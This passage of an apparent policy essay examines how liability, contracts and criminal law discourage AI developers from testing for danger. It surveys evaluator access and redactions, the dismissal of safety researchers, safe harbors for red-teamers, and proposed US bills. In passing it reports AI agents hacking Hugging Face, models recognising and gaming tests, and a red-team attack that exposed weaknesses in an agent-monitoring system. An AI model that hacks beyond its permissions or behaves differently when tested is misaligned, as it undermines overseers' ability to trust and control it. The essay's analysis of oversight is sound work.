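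OpenAI says it sets up outside work as open-ended testing, in which teams apply their own methods. This lets evaluators look for surprises, but an evaluator who receives only a model can't find out whether its developer cancelled a test. The evaluator would also need internal documents and conversations with staff. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, it received an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on, but it couldn't publish the answers.

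The developer's right to approve a report is the term of an outside tester's agreement most likely to worry a reader. METR (2026) stated at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol summary that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. An earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice. Approval by lawyers doesn't show that they removed anything damaging. When a reader asked about redactions in METR's report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR said they covered details of the checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none of them had affected METR's conclusions.

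The four participants in the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no right to approve the final publication, but any of them could have left early without the public learning that it had taken part. If one had left because of a bad result, readers would have seen a study of three companies and had no reason to ask about a fourth. This seriously weakens such reports as evidence of how the whole industry behaves.

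METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out such claims is ordinary scientific caution, but METR says the relationship also played a part. An evaluator can therefore come to prefer defensible findings even if nobody is likely to sue it.

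Companies can at least explain their redactions. METR (2026) checked the five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought that publishing the redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Anthropic didn't give lawsuits as a reason for any of the redactions, but a company that redacted something for fear of a lawsuit would be unlikely to say so.

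### Negotiations over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have editorial independence. On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

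According to these people, the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to a rival. The two sides had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Having employees watch could discourage staff from speaking openly to an evaluator. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would make it harder for them to compare companies, and few people have the skills to do this work.

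Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose when the cuts were large.

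Nobody in these accounts gives liability as the reason. Trade secrets are a believable explanation, since both companies sell closely competing products. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the speed at which AI improves a company's research would interest both a competitor and a regulator. A lawyer worried about a lawsuit could use the trade-secret clause to remove that figure, and readers couldn't tell the motive from the redaction. The Reuters report shows that the companies wanted control, but not whether fear of lawsuits was part of the reason.

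Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help attackers and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, counted six evaluators and reported that Anthropic couldn't veto what they published.

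METR's later work suggests that this independence is real. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, whereas Anthropic had concluded that they hadn't. Anthropic could redact private information from the review, yet the disagreement appeared in the first lines of the summary. In May, METR (2026) had also published a critical review of the equivalent section in the February report, along with an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make.

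METR had access to the private August report, so it could see estimates that outsiders could not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

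The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold, which a reader would have wanted to know. A lawyer might prefer the short version because it is easier to defend, but a communications team or a researcher who distrusted the estimate might prefer it too. The evaluator revealed what the sentence had left out, which a company with something to hide would want to avoid.

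### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three had already published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups giving their own account.

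Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't say what information the researchers had mishandled.

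Without that detail, an outsider can't tell who is right. A company that gives outside evaluators access still needs rules about what employees may send them, and an employee could break those rules with good intentions. The researchers also have an obvious interest in having their version believed. But if Korbak's job was to talk to METR, OpenAI should be able to explain which communication went too far without revealing its contents.

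Fear of litigation may have been the motive, but the timing is very weak evidence of it. California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in late September about the incident METR was investigating, and a defence lawyer would normally want to control what employees told outsiders about it. But METR had already published a detailed report on the hack in late August, and OpenAI also had ordinary commercial secrets to protect. Neither side has said that lawsuits played any part.

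The dismissals could affect testing whatever the motive was. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement. Employees who are unsure what could get them dismissed may give an evaluator only what it asks for, so the evaluator may never learn about a cancelled test. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but its list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators.

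OpenAI didn't stop working with METR altogether. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. A company determined to hide bad news from outsiders would be unlikely to agree to this, though OpenAI may have agreed before the dispute began.

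Employment contracts can also restrict what insiders tell the public. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, citing *The Washington Post*, Google DeepMind staff petitioned their managers to remove a clause that forbids them from criticising the company even after they leave. Google said it didn't plan to enforce the clause against former staff and had begun removing it from new contracts. But old contracts still contain it, and employees who can't afford a lawyer may not want to rely on a spokesperson's assurance.

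### Researchers without permission

Many outside testers have no contract with the developer and use ordinary accounts, so they must accept terms of service that often forbid the requests a safety test requires. To the company, a researcher who tries to get past a chatbot's refusals looks much like someone who wants the harmful answer.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven major developers and drew on their own experience as testers. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and some researchers feared lawsuits. Losing an account can end several projects at once, including those unrelated to the original complaint.

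The fear also changed which tests people ran. The paper describes researchers choosing milder attacks over dangerous ones, and text over more disturbing images. Some waited to see what happened to others before starting. Others shared their results only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and colleagues, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. They are still more direct than the evidence about company staff, because the people describing the effect had experienced it.

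Researchers worried most about claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts getting around technical locks. The threat from the computer fraud law has weakened. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that someone entitled to use information on a computer doesn't violate that law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The following year the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Neither decision prevents a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract. The department also wrote its policy with security flaws in mind, so it may not cover a test of whether a chatbot gives racist advice.

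Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise two kinds of safe harbor to researchers who act in good faith and follow company rules for reporting flaws. The legal safe harbor would protect them from being sued by the company for their research, and the technical one would protect their accounts from being suspended for it. Longpre and colleagues also suggested two ways to separate researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers: letting trusted universities or nonprofits approve accounts in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the safe harbor idea in March 2024.

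*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic safety research. Anthropic started paying outsiders who found ways past its safeguards in high-risk areas such as biological weapons. Cohere, a Canadian developer, permits adversarial testing but does not explicitly promise legal protection. As of February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and Meta reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

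A reward programme is only a partial substitute because the company decides which flaws count. It may pay someone who finds a new way past a biology filter, but a study of whether months of use make people anxious wouldn't qualify. Klyman and colleagues want legislators to require safe harbors if companies won't adopt them. They point to the EU, which already gives some researchers protected access to data from large social media platforms.

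According to PulseAugur, an automated news digest, METR conceded in a 2025 proposal that disclosure can discourage testing, as the economic models predicted. The proposal would give the most sensitive findings only to governments, selected researchers or trusted intermediaries. That would reduce the risk to a company's secrets and reputation, but a plaintiff who learned of a finding could still ask for it.

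### Tests that could be crimes

A company's promise not to sue a researcher doesn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Klyman and colleagues limit their proposed protections to research that is otherwise lawful. This limit excludes very little research on most dangers. The clearest exception is testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, because creating or keeping the result is a crime, whatever the tester's reason.

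The US federal ban on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child, and altered images of an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene images of children even if no real child exists. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects some purely virtual images that aren't obscene, but a tester can't know in advance whether an output will be protected. One federal defence covers people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them. It may help someone who comes across an image by accident, but it is of little use for a systematic test, which requires many attempts.

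Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, has argued that this exposes developers who test their safeguards to prosecution, and has called on Congress to protect good-faith testing. Prosecutors might well decline to charge a careful company that deleted everything at once, but its lawyers couldn't guarantee that, and the states have their own criminal laws. Even a test meant only to confirm that a model refuses carries some risk, because a single failure creates an illegal image.

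A company that fears a lawsuit worries about what a test will reveal, but running this test could be an offence even if nobody ever learned the result. The criminal deterrent is also much easier to document than the fear of lawsuits, since anyone can read the statutes. Criminal law is enough to explain why a developer leaves this test out of a system card, so there is no need to suspect that the developer preferred not to know the result.

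Developers and researchers can use lawful substitutes for tests that carry legal risk, such as checking training data. In 2023 David Thiel, then at Stanford, looked for known abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. He relied on digital fingerprints to find matches and on the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which could lawfully verify them, so he didn't have to view the images. The check confirmed more than 1,000 abuse images. It helped show what had gone into the models, but it couldn't show how well a particular company's safeguards worked.

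In Britain, making or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime, even if the images are realistic artificial ones. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material. The provision would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The bill was still before the House of Lords in early 2026, and if it passed, ministers would still have to grant the authorisations.

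A list of approved testers makes it easier to control how people store and destroy the material, and harder for an offender to pose as a researcher, but it excludes independent academics unless ministers add them. Once authorised, a company would lose its best excuse for not testing, so a court might reasonably expect it to run tests it could previously refuse on legal advice.

Secrecy laws create a similar problem for nuclear weapons evaluations. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design can be classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never saw a government secret. If a model produced a correct design detail, its developer might possess classified information without knowing it. No one could lawfully tell most of the developer's staff whether it was correct, and an evaluator with a security clearance couldn't publish the reason for its concern.

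Anthropic has dealt with this by letting specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal, test its models. In 2025 it announced that it and the agency had developed a filter to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency's specialists can check answers that Anthropic's employees can't. But they may have to report that an answer is dangerous without saying which part, and that makes the problem harder for engineers to fix.

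## Rules meant to make finding danger safer for developers

A legislature that wants developers to look for danger can increase their legal risk if they don't look or reduce their legal risk if they find something. Other industries have tried most of the available rules, some for decades.

### Mandatory testing

A developer that must run a test can't gain by skipping it. It also won't be the only company with a damaging result in its files, because its competitors have to run the same test.

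The 1976 US law on industrial chemicals failed partly because the Environmental Protection Agency generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that many people were exposed to it, before ordering the manufacturer to test it. By 2005 the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on sale when it began its reviews in 1979, according to the Government Accountability Office. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests. An AI law that required tests only for models already known to be dangerous would have the same flaw as the 1976 law.

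Companies can also prepare for a compulsory test. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and switch on their full pollution controls only then. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in emissions by testing cars on ordinary roads. AI models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to, so a fixed, public test is a weak basis for a legal requirement. A regulator could require open-ended testing, as the European code does, or change the tests without notice.

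A test's result can depend on who pays the tester. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there in which some auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, visited plants chosen at random, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

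### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer must pay for injuries its system causes even if it didn't know about the danger or took care to prevent it. It therefore gains no legal advantage from staying ignorant or from running a weak benchmark to look careful. Only tests that help it prevent injuries are worth paying for.

Weil helped design SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that would apply this idea to AI. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Under current law, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the conduct would be wrongful for a person, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen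 it. A developer might avoid liability by finding the danger and warning users so clearly that they should have foreseen it, which would reward both testing and disclosure.

Strict liability still allows punitive damages, so a company that finds a danger it can't fully fix may be worse off than one that never looked. Workers' compensation mostly removed this disincentive for injuries at work, because American employers pay regardless of fault and employees normally give up the right to sue for more. Studies disagree about its effect on safety. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that the system substantially reduced deaths at work, but Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose in states that adopted it in the early twentieth century. Payments are usually lower than a court would award, and workers with slow-developing diseases have struggled to prove that their jobs caused them.

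Liability may also do little to prevent catastrophes. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that managers tend to ignore such extreme losses instead of paying to prevent them. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes to address this by letting courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, even if the developer was not reckless. The penalty would then depend on how dangerous the system was rather than on what the company knew. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened.

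### Safe harbors for meeting a standard

Under a safe harbor, a developer that meets a stated standard escapes some or all liability. Hyperdimensional suggests that companies or a standards body could set best practices, and that a company with a better idea could ignore them and rely on its insurance. A developer that now fears what tests will reveal would have a reason to run at least the tests the standard lists, but it would gain no further legal protection from running others.

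Car makers show how closely companies can design for a particular test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, introduced a crash test that hits only the front corner on the driver's side. Only three of the first eleven luxury cars it tested did acceptably. Manufacturers then strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did equally well. An organisation that keeps changing its tests can limit this problem, but a legislature that writes a test into a statute may take years to replace it.

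Congress gave makers of the riskiest medical devices something close to a safe harbor in 1976. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients can't bring most state-law claims over a device that has passed full federal approval. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue a drug maker over a warning label that the government had approved. Device makers therefore have less legal reason than drug makers to search for new dangers after approval. The effect is hard to measure because regulators require both to report injuries.

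A safe harbor is less harmful if someone other than the protected company keeps looking for danger. In 1986 Congress shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits, but it also created a compensation fund and required doctors and manufacturers to report certain illnesses after vaccination. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach infection, went on sale in 1998. By July 1999, 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants had led health officials to recommend suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. A government copying this arrangement for AI would need a compensation fund and a public body with enough access to notice harm.

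Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over AI tools for doctors, lawyers and other professionals if the developers published a model card and documented the tool's known limitations. The bill doesn't require any particular test, so a developer that did little testing would have fewer known limitations to document.

### Keeping self-criticism out of court

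Some courts and legislatures have stopped plaintiffs from using an organisation's self-criticism as evidence. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge refused to let a patient's estate see the minutes of hospital staff meetings, reasoning that doctors wouldn't criticise one another frankly if their comments could appear in a malpractice suit. A few courts extended this "self-critical analysis" privilege to other organisations.

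In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply the privilege to a cruise line's routine safety reviews. It reasoned that companies rarely stop such reviews just because a plaintiff might read them, since they want to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. Most people who discussed the question with Schwarcz and colleagues said much the same about security assessments done before a data breach. The reasoning is less convincing when a danger wouldn't hurt the company's business and victims couldn't prove it without the company's research. California's state courts have also rejected the privilege.

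Every US state protects some records of medical peer review, and a 2005 federal law protects safety reports that hospitals send to approved organisations. Confidentiality hasn't been enough to make staff report problems. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital reporting systems had missed 86% of the harmful events its reviewers identified among Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't realised that the events counted as harm.

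Florida's voters decided in 2004 that the secrecy went too far and gave patients a right to see records of medical errors. Hospitals usually reply that peer review laws protect the discussion but not the patient's chart. A law for AI could draw the same line, letting plaintiffs see what a chatbot did in a test but not what researchers thought of it. Plaintiffs could still use the transcripts of the dangerous painkiller advice as evidence, but not the red-teamer's statement that she wouldn't release the chatbot. A jury considering punitive damages would then lose some of the best proof that the company had been warned.

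Admitting mistakes may cost less than lawyers fear. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the care had been unreasonable. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Kachalia and colleagues found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. A hospital error also usually affects one patient, while an AI developer that admits a fault might face claims from thousands of users.

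### Reporting near misses in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. The crew told United, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish them, took over in 1976. It removes names before sharing reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and hasn't broken the rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

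NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to warn airlines, airports and manufacturers about hazards. Fatal accidents have become much rarer, but aircraft, training and navigation also improved, so it's impossible to say how much the reports contributed. The system clearly led to more disclosure by protecting individuals from a regulator, but it doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits by passengers. After a Comair jet crashed in Kentucky in 2006, a federal judge refused to recognise a legal privilege for reports pilots had made under a similar airline programme.

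*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents at NIST, modelled on NASA's for aviation. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a description of an unusual failure might identify the developer. NIST could reduce that risk by publishing only combined findings, but other developers would then have less detail to learn from.

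### Lower fines for reporting violations

Under an EPA policy from 1995, a company that finds and reports its own violation of environmental law can avoid most of the fine. It must normally report within 21 days and fix the problem within 60. The agency waives all of the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, and 75% of that part if it found it some other way, so the policy rewards companies for auditing themselves. The EPA can still take back any profit from the violation, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm.

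*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the typical violation companies reported under the policy was minor, often a failure in record-keeping. But *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Toffel and Short's earlier work had found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after recent inspections or enforcement. A discount on a fine is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to get caught, and AI regulators have few inspectors.

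Like the Texas defence for companies that discover their own violations, the policy doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

### Section 230 and the penalty for moderating

The online service Prodigy screened messages for offensive language and appointed people to enforce rules on its boards. After an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a New York judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that this control made Prodigy a publisher, legally responsible for what its users wrote. Four years earlier, another court had treated CompuServe, which hadn't reviewed a newsletter before it went online, more like a bookshop that doesn't know what is in every book. Under these rulings, the legally safest policy for an online service was not to review what it carried.

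Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It also bars treating a service as the publisher of what other people post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this second protection even though the victim had told the company about false posts and asked it to remove them.

Services could now moderate without fear of being treated as publishers, and many did so on a huge scale. But a service that ignored every complaint received the same protection. Judge Frank Easterbrook observed in *Doe v. GTE Corp.* (2003) that companies that are immune whether or not they take precautions can be expected to save money and do nothing. Advertisers and users gave many services other reasons to moderate.

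Congress could have solved Prodigy's problem by providing only that efforts to moderate can't increase a service's liability. A similar rule for AI would stop courts from holding a developer to a higher duty because it chose to monitor or test. The developer would still be liable for a danger it found and ignored. The rule would help a company that worries about taking on new duties more than one that worries about what its tests will reveal.

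### Insurance

An insurer can ask for test results before it sells a policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose contributors include insurers, academics and employees of AI companies, proposes that insurers use evaluation scores to set prices and run or require red teaming. Insurers normally rely on years of past claims, but the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so past claims soon become a poor guide to future ones.

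Insurers pay when a system fails, so they have a reason to prefer tests that predict failure over tests that merely look good. An industry can also learn from claims how to prevent injuries. The paper's example is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from malpractice claims and used it to improve medical practice. This contributed to a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to get.

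Immunity in exchange for certification would weaken both effects. An insurer that never had to pay for a certified model's failures would have no reason to look beyond the certificate, and it would have fewer claims to learn from.

So far, insurers put little pressure on developers. Most of the risk from AI agents falls under older policies that don't mention AI, so insurers don't price it. The paper recommends clearer coverage, but it also advises insurers to consider excluding losses that begin with a failure at a model's developer. Three companies supply more than 80% of the models in use, so one fault could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Ordinary insurance would therefore influence the businesses that use agents more than the companies that build the models.

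For catastrophes, the paper suggests a mutual insurer for frontier developers, along with catastrophe bonds and government support. Members would pay for one another's disasters, so they would want to know whether the others test properly. Competitors might refuse to share such information, though American nuclear operators have reviewed one another's plants since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and keep the reports confidential. Abraham and Schwarcz, however, argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make their customers safer.

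### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a company cancelled a test, so protecting employees who report this makes it riskier for the company to avoid learning about dangers.

Money, as well as protection, appears to encourage whistleblowing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in industries where such rewards weren't available. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or seen their duties change. A reward taken from recovered money would be harder to apply to AI safety, since a cancelled test may not have cost the government anything.

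Companies may respond to whistleblowers by letting fewer employees see sensitive results, as former Meta researchers say their company did after Frances Haugen's leak. A law that protects reports to managers and regulators reduces this problem by giving worried employees an alternative to the press. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect both kinds of report. It would cover dangers to public safety even if no law has been broken, including cases where a company hasn't run a test because no law requires it.

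A draft of the House's leading AI bill that circulated in June 2026 included a similar protection, a ban on retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no such provision in the version introduced in July.

### The FRONTIER Act

That bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

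The bill's strictest rules apply to developers that, over three years, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks, and would report at least every six months. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff, so the verifier could discover that a manager had rejected a proposed test.

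Under the bill, an organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The government could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods over time.

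Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, though, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that this can lead to lenient reports. The threat of losing a licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but only if officials notice poor tests before a disaster exposes them.

Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. The only exception would be when a plaintiff proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier could therefore try an unusual test without worrying that a jury would later blame it for missing something. But it would also have less to fear from doing careless work, and victims would lose a possible source of compensation.

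Developers get no such immunity. The bill would override state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, including SB 53, but preserve laws that don't single out AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law. It would exempt the verifiers' full reports from public records requests, but that exemption wouldn't stop a plaintiff from seeking them in discovery. A developer would still have a legal reason to keep unwelcome findings out of its files, but an outsider with access to its staff would make this harder.

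Unlike SB 53, the bill would require developers to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. They would have 72 hours to report it after learning enough to believe it had happened. All these rules concern catastrophic risk, so they wouldn't require anyone to study whether chatbots make users anxious. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry had already resisted the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules.

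### Senators' proposals for liability

At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

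The bill is less strict than Hawley's slogan. According to a Chinese-language report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Frontier developers already publish their models' hacking scores, so they could hardly deny knowing. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which gives developers a reason to test safeguards in ways a jury would find convincing.

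Murphy said that executives could go to prison. That risk might make them ask harder questions before a release, or prefer not to receive certain reports. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that criminal laws requiring intent fit AI agents badly and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Strict liability would give developers less reason to choose tests for their appearance.

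Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called for mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, carried out by evaluators embedded in the companies. He also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning that agents produce as they work. A company that had to keep those records couldn't delete them to avoid leaving evidence, though it could still choose not to read them.

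A separate bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI. Government testers would choose some of the tests, including tests for risks such as loss of control that a developer might prefer to describe vaguely. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

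### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic called for moving "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", Quartz (2026) reported. On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers and their models.

The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic.

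Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the draft bill, evaluators would certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". This would favour quick, familiar tests over probing ones. A serious evaluator could still do excellent work, but a developer could easily hire a less demanding one.

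The draft would also require the government to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would not have to defer to the evaluators. An evaluator that expected to defend its finding before a sceptical judge might rely on results that are easy to prove. Hashim still thinks the draft handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

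Anthropic promised to revise the wording in its leaked AI safety bill that would override state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On December 7, Dario Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it, and that his team had gone further than intended (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*). Bills that Congress hasn't passed will expire when its current term ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

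### Likely effects of each remedy

Some of these rules could work together. For example, a legislature could require tests and also protect employees who report that a company faked them. The table gives the likely effect of each rule on its own.

| Remedy | More looking | More informative tests | More disclosure | Compensation for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Yes, for the dangers covered | Only if the rules allow open-ended or changing tests | Only if results must be published | Indirect, through better evidence |
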